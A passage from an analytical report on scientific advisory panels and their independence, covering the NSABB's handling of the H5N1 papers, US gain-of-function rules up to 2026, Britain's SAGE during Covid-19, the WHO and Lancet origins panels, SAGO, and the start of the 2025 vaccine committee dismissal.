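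Osterholm was also right that redaction was no longer available. Maher wrote that officials had essentially ruled it out, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. This wasn't necessarily manipulation, because offering redaction would have been misleading if nobody could make it work. But the judgement against redaction came, awkwardly, from a WHO meeting that included the authors, their funder and their editors. The American board had kept such people in the role of witnesses, yet they belonged to a group that had helped to narrow its choice.

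None of this shows that officials intended a particular result. Patterson wrote that there was "no 'right answer'" towards which the NIH had tried to steer the board, and Osterholm's own disclaimer about motives makes a charge of deliberate steering hard to establish. Nor can anyone know whether a fairer agenda would have changed the advice. If three of the twelve members who favoured publication had switched sides, the vote would have been tied; four would have made a majority against. That isn't many, given that the whole board had opposed full publication four months earlier. But all 18 voters, including Osterholm, also changed their advice on Kawaoka's paper, so the revisions and new information must have persuaded even the sceptics on some points.

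*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. Osterholm's complaint about the next paper also had some basis. He revealed in his letter that Fouchier had told the board of a further result that was not in the manuscript and would raise the same problem.

### A funder with its own advisers

The NIH had an institutional conflict of interest because it had funded both studies. If the board had concluded that the experiments were too dangerous to describe, people would have asked why the NIH had funded them. NIH staff drew up the agenda for the meeting that reviewed the studies. CIDRAP News reported in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* that the NIH then passed the board's advice to its own director, Francis Collins, and to the health secretary.

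The NIH seems to have had concerns beyond getting the papers published. The health department accepted the board's first recommendation, which embarrassed its grantees, and in Geneva Fauci declined to support full publication. A funder wants to protect its scientists, but it also wants to avoid blame for an accident and to keep Congress from writing stricter laws.

Keim told the senators that there were "inherent conflicts of interest between the funding agencies and the investigators", and that the government therefore needed "external eyes". But the board itself had little independence. When a senator asked whether it might help the White House review risky projects, Keim replied, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do ..." The answer got a laugh, but it was accurate. The board could speak freely on the questions it was given, but it could not choose them or call a meeting.

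On the first day of the March meeting, the government released a policy that left much of the sorting to the funding agencies. Each had to search its own projects for "dual use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could directly misuse. Fauci's institute looked at 381 outside grants and contracts and found 10, seven of them on flu. It found none among 404 projects by its own scientists, possibly because that research was safer. The agencies were classifying their own projects, as they had with nanotechnology, and outsiders could not check the result.

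Thomas Inglesby directed the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity and had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. At the hearing, he sensibly suggested that the NIH describe the 10 cases to other scientists without identifying the researchers, so that people could learn what had caused concern and how the agency had dealt with it.

### The turnover of 2014

The board did not meet between November 2012 and the autumn of 2014, and members said they didn't know why. On 13 July 2014 the board's executive director, Mary Groesch, emailed 11 of the 23 voting members to say that their service was ending and the NIH had found replacements. The timing looked bad because government laboratories had just admitted to mishandling anthrax and H5N1, and someone had found forgotten smallpox samples in a government building. Begley and Morgan, of Reuters, wrote that officials had "dismissed"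 the scientists, two of whom said the message came without warning.

The NIH described the change as routine. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was among the 11, told CIDRAP News (*Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*) that he had "some suspicion" of a link to positions members had taken, but no objective evidence. Keim, who was also leaving, rejected the idea. The facts mostly support Keim, since the 11 were the last of the original members and the NIH had extended their terms several times, so length of service explains who left. The board also kept some experienced members, as five of the 12 regular voting members listed in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) for that October had signed the 2012 article in *Science*.

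Relman was more upset about the two years in which the board did not meet, when, he said, it had been ignored and "in essence, silenced". A health department spokesman denied that the NIH had sidelined its advisers, according to the Lincoln Daily News, and Republican members of Congress wrote to Collins about the board's role. Whatever the reason for the gap, it shows that rules about members' interests cannot by themselves make a panel independent, because an agency can avoid inconvenient advice by not convening the panel, without replacing its members or slanting its agenda.

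### A pause and a commissioned study

On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and a similar disease, MERS. According to the NSABB, the government asked the reconstituted board first to advise on the design and conduct of a study of risks and benefits, and then to make formal recommendations.

The NIH commissioned the study from an outside group. This was a considerable improvement on March 2012, when board members had two days and relied heavily on the researchers' own account of the benefits. The board helped to design the study, which made the results more likely to answer its questions. The NIH was still paying for the main evidence about research it funded, though the outside group did the analysis and a public board watched.

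In 2016 the board proposed extra oversight for the small subset of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The health department adopted a framework for reviewing them in 2017. Under it, a group from across the department considers the riskiest proposals before the NIH can fund them.

The NIH decides which proposals reach that group. At Fauci's former institute, for example, an internal committee decides whether proposals need further review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, found that the NIH had referred four projects since 2018. Researchers modified three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. Four may be the right number if such experiments are rare, but to be sure, an outsider would need to know which proposals the internal committee did not send on,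 and why.

The board reviewed the rules again in 2022 and 2023, after many people had come to suspect that such research caused the Covid-19 pandemic. It recommended covering more pathogens and removing exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The White House science office issued a broader policy in May 2024, but a new administration soon set out to replace it.

### From oversight to prohibition

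In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to write stricter rules for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to arrange for funding to be suspended until the rules were ready. The NIH suspended projects in June. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further in addressing the institutional conflict of interest by creating an independent board with the power to approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk research.

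The GAO published its assessment during this suspension. Its auditors thought that the health department's agencies had reasonable procedures for assessing risk, but that the public could see too little of the results. The NIH, for instance, told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The agencies had already reported risks and precautions to the White House, and some of their officials favoured publishing general figures. The FDA said it did not publish such information because nobody required it to.

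In 2023 the GAO had also asked the department to disclose more about the expertise and make-up of the group that reviews the riskiest proposals. By December 2025 the department had not done so. Meanwhile, the NIH had told universities to post their local biosafety committees' minutes online and had begun publishing the committees' membership lists itself, so the universities' reviewers were working more openly than the department's.

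The auditors also interviewed eight experts, chosen to cover a range of views. Seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven that it could pose risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The four who thought it had were counting knowledge that fed into later work, while the sceptics counted only a vaccine or drug that came directly from such an experiment. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but this is roughly the disagreement that divided the board in 2012.

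The new policy appeared in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, called it the first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research", in a statement quoted by Salgado (2026), in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*. A Chinese article on the reaction, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives the main provisions:

- The government will not fund seven kinds of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system.
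- The rules appear to cover all pathogens, where earlier ones concentrated on those that might cause a pandemic.
- An independent committee, not the funding agency, will review any project that may fall under the ban.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

The independent committee addresses the conflict that Keim described in 2012. Its effect will depend on who appoints its members and whether they publish their reasons. If the White House appoints them, the committee would not share the NIH's interest in defending NIH grants, but it might acquire an interest in defending the administration's ban.

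SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Critics took this as a sign that officials were suspending too broad a range of research.

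In August the NIH also proposed a new biosafety policy for all biological hazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would replace the nearly 50-year-old guidelines on recombinant DNA that grew out of Asilomar.

### The warning about mirror life

The July policy also bars federal money for work on "mirror life". Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and natural cells use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but it could in theory threaten all life on Earth, partly because immune systems might fail to recognise it.

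In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Relman, who had left the biosecurity board ten years earlier, was among them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply because the group was neither an agency's committee nor a standing body. Like the signatories of the Berg letter, the scientists had taken up a hazard on their own initiative.

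Some of the 38 had a stake in the research. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. A scientist who argues against her own research programme is more believable than one who defends it. But several signatories worked on biosecurity, a field that gains attention and money from a new hazard. Some also did research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, and the group wanted that research to continue. Treating molecules differently from cells is scientifically reasonable, because a molecule can't reproduce, but it also left these members' own work unrestricted, as the signatories of 1974 had done with some of theirs.

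The authors published a consensus statement, so evidence of disagreement has to come from outside the group. 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that scientists were still divided over whether to ban the work at this stage, and that no government had yet banned it by law. The American policy withholds federal money but doesn't stop privately funded laboratories. The administration says it wants legislation to cover private research as well, which Congress would have to pass.

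## Covid-19: emergency science advice in Britain and the United States

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, ministers took most of their scientific advice from one panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government assembles SAGE for a particular emergency, and it had previously sat only for short periods. For Covid-19 it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report of Baroness Hallett's public inquiry into the pandemic. SAGE gave ministers one agreed account of the evidence and didn't vote, unlike the American biosecurity board, which had published a split vote in 2012 with reasons from each side.

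### Who was in the room

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members, so its organisers could change the panel from one meeting to the next. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They and the secretariat invited specialists in whatever seemed most urgent, including people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. But Vallance told the inquiry that organisers tended to appoint experts who were already "known", which he called a risk to diversity.

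Some people attended as participants, who debated the science, and others as observers from government departments, who could ask a question or clarify a point and then report back. Much of the detailed work happened in other groups:

- SPI-M-O compared models of the epidemic from several universities before passing its conclusions to SAGE.
- SPI-B advised on how people were likely to behave.
- NERVTAG, a standing committee of the health department, assessed the threat from new respiratory viruses. It stayed formally separate but took questions from SAGE.

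These groups had recruitment problems of their own. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O and that this made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said that nobody had time for a systematic search for members, and that only people who could free themselves from their jobs and homes could contribute much. Most advisers were unpaid, so joining at short notice was easier for those with accommodating employers. Graham Medley, a co-chair of SPI-M-O, described its links with SPI-B as "non-existent initially", although epidemic models depend heavily on how people behave.

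### One text for ministers

After each meeting the secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement, the co-chairs approved them, and officials sent them around the government. The idea of a consensus statement came from Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu, which recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

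Whitty said that SAGE was supposed to give a central view and, where necessary, show how widely opinions differed from it. Some minutes did this by giving a confidence level for each finding, but Hallett found that the secretariat used these ratings only occasionally, and Whitty thought it should have used them more consistently from the start. The minutes also left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who served on SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and so steers policy "along a particular route".

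There is a reasonable case for the single view. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, said that a prime minister who received several opinions would ask his two chief advisers which one to believe. He would then rely on one person's judgement instead of a conclusion many specialists had tested. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also said that the process "does not require the suppression of dissent", and cited participants who remembered robust discussion.

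But a robust discussion helps a minister only if the minister receives some account of it. Whitty said that he and Vallance also described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that observers could correct the minutes if they thought them wrong. The briefings helped only those who attended them or read a note of them, and Hallett doubted whether officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes. Scotland's equivalent of SAGE also aimed for consensus, but it recorded in its written advice when there was none, as did the Welsh group. This suggests that a panel could report disagreement while working at speed, though both panels were smaller than SAGE and did less of the work.

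On 20 September 2020 Boris Johnson, the prime minister, also held a "challenge" meeting with dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The meeting exposed him to arguments missing from the minutes, but his office, not the panel, chose which dissenters he heard.

### The minutes of 13 March 2020

SAGE's fifteenth meeting on the virus shows how much a consensus text could leave out. Data for the models were arriving five to seven days late, and participants concluded that Britain had more cases and was further into its epidemic than they had thought. They supported isolating households with a case and having elderly and vulnerable people keep their distance from others, and were still considering wider measures.

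The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) also record that participants were "unanimous" that any country trying to stop transmission entirely would face a second peak later. Keeping infections very low leaves most people susceptible, so the virus can spread again as soon as restrictions end. According to the New Statesman (2020), SAGE assumed that the problem would end only when the population became immune, preferably through a vaccine.

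That argument was sound, but it didn't settle what Britain should do. Even if a second peak was nearly certain, a country might want to suppress the first one to gain time for testing, treatments and vaccines. Whether the delay was worth it was partly a political question. A minister who read that SAGE was unanimous about a second peak could easily have concluded that it was also unanimous against suppression. Readers of the 1977 Falmouth letter could make a similar mistake, taking agreement on one question about *E. coli* for agreement on two.

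The messages in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emails between Jeremy Farrar, John Edmunds and Neil Ferguson (SAGE)* (2023) date from the day before the meeting, and the Inquiry's catalogue describes the three men as "dissenting UK Government decisions". The emails show that prominent advisers had objections which a summary of agreed science had no obvious place for. They don't show that the word "unanimous" was wrong, because the men could disagree with the government without disagreeing with SAGE about a second peak.

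The options were also incomplete. Edmunds told the inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. This doesn't mean anyone had told the modellers to avoid the subject. Vallance and Whitty were the only route between SAGE and ministers, and Edmunds called both men "scrupulous" about not repeating what they heard in government. This protected the scientists from pressure but left them guessing at what ministers would consider. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that advice seemed to vanish into "a black hole". The modellers may therefore have narrowed ministers' options by trying to be realistic. Johnson announced a national lockdown ten days after the meeting.

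Small differences in wording could also matter. Another version of the minutes, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), advised household isolation and distancing for the vulnerable "as soon as practical". The version the government published in May was less firm about the timing. With the epidemic doubling every few days, a minister might have acted on that difference.

### Names, political advisers and shares

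At first, the government published neither SAGE's minutes nor the names of its participants. Its established practice was to publish minutes only after an emergency had ended, and the WHO had withheld names in much the same way in 2009. Other scientists therefore could not check what science ministers were referring to when they told the public, at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, that they were "following the science" or something close to it.

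The secrecy ended in stages, after Vallance pressed for publication. The government released a first set of papers on 20 March, the names of participants who agreed to be named on 4 May, and the minutes of every meeting up to then on 29 May. After that, it usually published minutes and papers within two weeks. Vallance later said it should have done so from the beginning.

Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, told the inquiry that publishing SAGE's advice led to more abuse of the scientists, some of whom needed counselling and security advice, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Whitty favoured publishing advice by default but was warier about publishing names, because threats to scientists or their families might discourage good people from serving. The risk of threats is a stronger argument for anonymity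 than the WHO's fear of lobbyists, but it doesn't apply to the minutes, which the government could have published without names.

The attendance lists show that political advisers were present. Ben Warner, an adviser to Johnson, observed many meetings from 20 February, and Dominic Cummings, Johnson's most powerful aide, attended four in March and April. Hallett classes both as observers, but the *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), for 5 March, listed them among the "SAGE participants". Officials later attached a note that separated scientific experts from those attending for the government. Observers can help a panel by explaining what ministers need to know. But scientists may speak less freely in front of the prime minister's chief aide, and readers can't tell from the minutes whether this happened because the minutes don't attribute remarks.

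The government published a register of the participants' interests only months after it published their names. By then Vallance's own interests had caused a dispute. He had led research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline until 2018, and in September 2020 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that he still held a deferred bonus of about £600,000 in the company's shares. The company was developing a Covid-19 vaccine with Sanofi, and the government had agreed to buy up to 60 million doses. The government replied that it had managed his interests when it appointed him and that he had no say in vaccine contracts.

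The shares were a conflict of interest even if they never affected his advice, and no evidence emerged that they did. Keeping him away from contracts dealt with the most direct way he could have benefited, but he also advised the government on vaccines more generally. Publishing the holding and the arrangements for managing it before a newspaper found the shares would have let people judge whether those arrangements were enough.

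### A rival panel

In spring 2020 David King, a chief scientific adviser under an earlier government, convened a group of scientists called Independent SAGE. Susan Michie, a psychologist who also advised the official panel through SPI-B, told the inquiry that the group was formed mainly because of the secrecy around SAGE. It held its first public meeting online on 4 May, the day the government released the names of SAGE's participants, and then gave regular briefings where journalists and the public could ask questions.

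Independent SAGE was more open than SAGE about its discussions but not much more open in how it recruited. King and his colleagues invited people they thought suitable, as Vallance and Whitty had done for SAGE, and did not want to spend time on an open call. Several members were already critics of the government's strategy. The group therefore added opposing views to the public debate but was not itself a balanced panel.

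Critics objected that Independent SAGE mixed scientific advice with campaigning. SAGE was supposed to describe the evidence and leave policy to ministers, whereas Independent SAGE recommended policies, including driving infections as close to zero as possible, and argued for them in the media. Its name also made it easy to mistake for an official body. The criticism is fair in part, because whether to aim for zero depends on how people weigh deaths against lost schooling, income and freedom, and scientists have no special authority on that. But the group argued in public, where people could see its commitments and respond to them. SAGE's narrower role didn't entirely keep it out of policy either, as the slow modelling of lockdowns showed.

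### What the inquiry recommended

Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well and needed no fundamental change, and that consensus had been effective on balance. She accepted that recording every variant of opinion would have taken too long. She wrote that in future the minutes should state how confident the group is, highlight uncertainties and explain their causes, and that the panel should offer ministers a range of options. These changes would address much of Woolhouse's complaint, though a list of options still wouldn't show that, say, four of twenty experts preferred a different course.

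She did not make her main advice about disagreement one of the inquiry's 19 formal recommendations. The government concentrated on those 19 in its response and passed her other findings to policy teams (UK Government, 2026), so this advice got no detailed public answer. The table compares the recommendations most relevant to SAGE with the replies.

| Hallett's recommendation | The government's reply, March 2026 |
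|---|---|
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls for applications. | A register already exists. Officials will improve selection during 2026, but open calls are a "longer-term ambition" because sorting the applications could take a lot of work. |
| Publish technical advice and expert groups' minutes at the earliest opportunity, unless there is a good reason not to. | Officials will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable. The government of the day would weigh the risks. |
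| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to send representatives from the outset. | Their chief scientific advisers will be invited to observe from the outset and may become participants. |
| Give advisers standard terms, including pay when the work takes them away from their jobs. | Officials will review the terms by 2027 and write guidance on compensating employers. |

In its reply on publishing advice, the government left more room for secrecy than Hallett did. She gave commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege as examples of good reasons to withhold advice. The government added that ministers might consider the maturity of the advice and "public opinion". Ministers could have used either ground to justify keeping SAGE's minutes secret in March 2020, when the advice was immature and the public was anxious.

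One of Hallett's formal recommendations on scientific advice deals with divided roles, but none deals with members' financial interests. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised the whole Northern Ireland government while also helping to run its health department. He told the inquiry that it almost seemed he was "trying to wear two hats". Hallett wanted the post to become independent of the department.

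### The American letters

The US National Academies answered urgent questions about Covid-19 with letters of a few pages, which they called rapid expert consultations. In early 2020 they set up a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases at the government's request. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had led the review of the WHO's response to swine flu. When the White House science office sent a question, a few specialists drafted a reply, outside reviewers read it, and the Academies usually sent and published it within days, whereas an ordinary study often takes them more than a year.

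A letter of 8 April 2020 examined whether homemade fabric masks stopped infected wearers from passing on the virus. Two committee members, Richard Besser and Baruch Fischhoff, prepared it with help from other experts, including Michael Osterholm, the biosecurity board's dissenter in 2012. They found the evidence inconclusive. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recommended cloth face coverings five days earlier, so even at this pace the letter came too late to inform that decision. A letter of 1 April, on whether people might spread the virus simply by breathing or talking, came in time.

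The letters were more open than SAGE's early minutes because they named their authors and reviewers and reached the public at about the same time as officials. The Academies kept outside review and saved time mainly by asking narrow questions and using very few authors. They gave up the long debate among people from different fields that a full committee would have had, and the chance for a member to write a minority statement. A letter could report that the evidence was inconclusive without showing whether other specialists would have read the same studies differently.

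A standing committee also lets an organiser check members' declarations of interest before an emergency question arrives. The Academies' general policy on conflicts of interest applies to these members. But nobody knows in advance what the question will be, and an expert with no conflict over infectious disease in general may have one over a particular test, drug or type of mask. A fresh declaration for each letter, printed beside the authors' names, would take perhaps an hour.

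## Covid-19: the origins panels and the dismissal of the US vaccine committee

Nobody has established how the virus that causes Covid-19 first infected people, and scientists and governments still disagree. Most of the published evidence points to an animal, but China has not released the records that outsiders would need to assess whether the virus came from an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where doctors identified the first cases. Three panels took up the question from 2020 onwards. Two lost much of their credibility over who their members were and who controlled them, and the third published its main report with four of its 27 members missing from the list of authors. In 2025 the American health secretary dismissed every member of a different panel, which advises on vaccines, citing conflicts of interest as his reason.

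### The mission to Wuhan

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, which assumed that the virus came from an animal. However, under the terms of reference that the WHO negotiated with China in July, no hypothesis was to be excluded. The terms also provided that the final membership of the international team "should be agreed by both China and WHO" (WHO, 2020).

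The Wall Street Journal's *How The WHO's Hunt For Covid's Origins Stumbled In China* described this as a veto. A WHO spokesman replied that China had not weighed in on the selection or objected to anyone. Both could be true, since an organiser may avoid proposing people it expects a host to reject if the host has the power to refuse names. The WHO reviewed about 40 CVs. The United States had put forward three government experts, and American officials said the WHO contacted none of them.

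The WHO chose one scientist from the United States, the zoologist Peter Daszak. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory suspected of being the source of the virus. Daszak said that he had described this work in his declaration to the WHO, which decided that it posed no conflict of interest. That decision is hard to defend, because outsiders could reasonably suspect that Daszak would not want a partner his organisation had helped fund to have caused the pandemic.

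The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts and worked from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international experts spent half of that time in quarantine. Chinese researchers had searched 76,000 medical records from late 2019 and picked out 92 patients who might have had Covid-19, but could not confirm any of the cases. The international experts thought 92 was far too few and asked for the anonymised raw data so that they could apply their own criteria. The Chinese side refused. The team spent about three hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where it heard presentations and asked questions but did not inspect the original safety and experiment logs.

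On 8 February the two halves of the team faced each other across a hotel conference room and voted by show of hands on four explanations. They used a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely", and the joint report, WHO (2021), gives these results:

- The virus passed through an intermediate animal: likely to very likely.
- It jumped directly from its original animal host: possible to likely.
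- It arrived on frozen food or packaging: possible.
- It escaped in a laboratory accident: extremely unlikely.

The report calls this an "arbitrary Likert opinion scale" (a Likert scale is a set of graded answers, as in a survey). It proposes follow-up studies for only the first three explanations. Health Policy Watch, a news site, complained that the team had cited no objective criteria for the rankings.

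Team members said the verdict on the laboratory was unanimous. Daszak told The Wall Street Journal that he had waited until everyone else had given an opinion, because of the sensitivities around his work. Voting last is a weak substitute for recusal, especially for someone who had co-led one of the three working groups. The open vote was a bigger problem, and a secret ballot would have taken only a few minutes. Many of the Chinese scientists reported to a government that had already ruled out a laboratory accident, and they voted by a show of hands in front of everyone in the room.

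When the report came out, a journalist asked how the team had decided on the rankings and whether it had published the members' individual estimates. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO food safety scientist who led the team, answered that its members had argued until they reached consensus, according to WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021). He said a report with two or three sets of views "would not have been very helpful".

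Ben Embarek later gave a less flattering account to a Danish documentary crew. According to U.S. Right to Know's *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in 'ugly' meeting*, he described a bargain in which the report could discuss the laboratory hypothesis if the team ranked it "extremely unlikely". U.S. Right to Know campaigns on the subject and is not neutral, and Ben Embarek has since blamed a mistranslation. The South China Morning Post's *WHO denies shift on Covid-19 origin probe* reported that the WHO denied the interview showed any change of position. If there was a bargain, the report's most quoted phrase was partly the result of negotiation.

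Even without a bargain, the scale could be read in two ways. Ben Embarek explained that the rankings had helped the team decide what to study next, and that it would not start with the laboratory. That is a sensible way to plan research, but most readers naturally took "extremely unlikely" as an estimate of probability. Several members said afterwards that they had lacked the authority, expertise or access to investigate a laboratory properly. The team could have left the laboratory explanation unranked and said why.

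The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disagreed with the panel his organisation had convened. On 11 February he told member states that all hypotheses remained open, and four days later he argued with the team on a video call. Daszak wrote in an email that Tedros had "openly tried to get us to change the conclusions". The WHO disputes this and says that Tedros only explained why the ranking was unsubstantiated. The team kept the ranking in its report despite the objections from the organisation that appointed it, but it is much less clear that the team was independent of China, its host.

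### The Lancet task force

Daszak also chaired the second panel, a task force on the origins of the virus. The medical journal *The Lancet* had set up a commission on Covid-19 under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, which formed the task force. The Lancet COVID-19 Commission's *Task Force Statement* (2020) lists Daszak as the task force's chair in December 2020.

By then Daszak had publicly backed a statement, published in *The Lancet* in February 2020, that dismissed the idea of a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory and ended, "We declare no competing interests." Emails released that November showed that he had organised it. In *Covid-19*, a news report in the BMJ, Thacker wrote that EcoHealth Alliance had passed around $600,000 to the Wuhan institute. In June 2021 *The Lancet* added half a page about EcoHealth's funding of researchers in China and its studies of recombinant bat viruses.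 Daszak left the task force's work the same month. Thacker calls this a resignation, while the commission called it a recusal.

Gerald Keusch, of Boston University, took over as chair. Sachs decided that five of the task force's 12 members, including both chairs, had potential conflicts of interest through direct or indirect ties to the Wuhan laboratory. He dissolved the task force in September 2021, after ten months of work.

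Keusch blamed Sachs. According to Science's *Fights over confidentiality pledge and conflicts of interest* (2021), he said that Sachs had not trusted the members to give the laboratory hypothesis a fair hearing and had demanded access to their confidential interviews. The members had promised not to identify the experts they interviewed, who came from both sides of the debate. Keusch said "our mistake" was to think that the task force was independent of the commission that sponsored it.

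Sachs had a reasonable case about the ties, but he was also committed to a view of his own. *The COVID Lab-Leak Theory, Jeffrey Sachs, and Peter Daszak* recounts that early in the pandemic he called the laboratory theory "reckless and dangerous". By June 2021 he had published an essay calling for an independent investigation of research at Wuhan that the US National Institutes of Health had helped to fund. When he dissolved the panel he chaired, he had changed his mind and suspected that its members had not. He may have been right to dissolve it, but nobody outside the dispute could separate his objection to their ties from his objection to their views.

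The commission could have avoided much of this at the start by choosing a chair who had not worked with the Wuhan institute and publishing members' ties to it alongside their names. Instead, readers learned about Daszak's role in the 2020 statement from a campaign group's document request, and many then doubted everything else he had said. Excluding everyone who had worked with the institute would have deprived the panel of a lot of knowledge, because few people understood bat coronaviruses and many of them had worked there or with its staff, as it was a leading centre for studying them.

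### An open call at the WHO

In August 2021 the WHO publicly invited applications for its next origins panel, the permanent Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Applicants sent a CV, a cover letter and a signed declaration of interests, according to The Guardian Nigeria. More than 700 people applied. In October the WHO named 26 proposed members and gave the public two weeks to comment, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO Announces Proposed Members of its Scientific Advisory Group* (2021). The review of the swine flu response had recommended a similar procedure ten years earlier.

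All the proposed members were health or natural scientists, although the WHO had also called for experts in ethics and social science. In response to the consultation, the WHO reopened applications for three days to attract such experts, along with specialists in biosafety and biosecurity, the South China Morning Post reported. The group started work with 27 members.

SAGO's members had to be free of "any real, potential, or apparent conflicts of interest", but U.S. Right to Know objected that several nominees were not (*Public comments on the WHO Scientific Advisory Group* (2021)). Thacker (2021), in *Covid-19*, a second BMJ report, counted seven nominees who had been on the mission to Wuhan. Four of them, Thea Fischer, Elmoubasher Farag, Hung Nguyen-Viet and John Watson, later signed SAGO's main report. Part of SAGO's task was to evaluate the mission's findings, so they were reviewing their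 own work. Their membership brought useful continuity, and they did not defend the old ranking to the end. They signed a report concluding that nobody can yet rule out a laboratory accident. Still, an open call doesn't remove this kind of conflict if the organiser then picks the same people.

SAGO published preliminary findings in June 2022, about seven months after the WHO set it up. It recommended further investigation of all the possible explanations, including a laboratory accident. Three members objected to further study of the laboratory explanation because they saw no new scientific evidence for it, according to CBS News. A one-sentence footnote, quoted by Health Policy Watch, served as a brief minority statement, giving their objection and reason and naming them as Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Carlos Morel of Brazil and Yungui Yang of China.

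### Four missing names

The main report took another three years, by which time SAGO had met 52 times. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, published on 27 June 2025, concludes that the available evidence best supports an animal origin, but that the question remains open. SAGO found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately engineered the virus. It could not assess whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the staff health records and biosafety documents that the WHO had requested. The WHO had also asked the German and American governments for information and had not received everything it needed.

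The report has 23 authors. A footnote to the list accounts for the other four members:

- Yang, Dedkov and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors.
- Morel also asked not to be listed, and he resigned from SAGO on 13 June, two weeks before publication.

In all, one member resigned and four withheld their names. Press accounts that mention only three, such as ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025), leave out Morel. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, said the group had not reached a consensus, and Tedros acknowledged that not every member agreed on every point.

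Unlike the 2022 footnote, this one gives no reasons. Readers can only guess from the earlier footnote what troubled Dedkov, Morel and Yang, and Ly had not joined their objection. The four may have disagreed with the conclusion about laboratories or with the criticism of China, or feared repercussions in their own countries. SAGO had more than three years to write its report, so lack of time can't explain why the reasons are missing. The members may have preferred not to give any, but SAGO could at least have stated in the report that it had invited them to.

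*COVID's origins*, which the 23 authors published in *Nature* in 2026, repeated their conclusion. The WHO has kept the open procedure. In April it proposed 24 members for a second term and again asked for comments (*Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026)). Better recruitment made SAGO more credible than the mission to Wuhan, but could not get it the missing records.

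### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Daszak's ties damaged two origins panels because the public learned of them late. In 2025, the US government dismissed its vaccine committee over ties that members had largely declared already.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Most private insurers have to cover the vaccines that the CDC recommends on the committee's advice. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccine policy, removed all 17 members.

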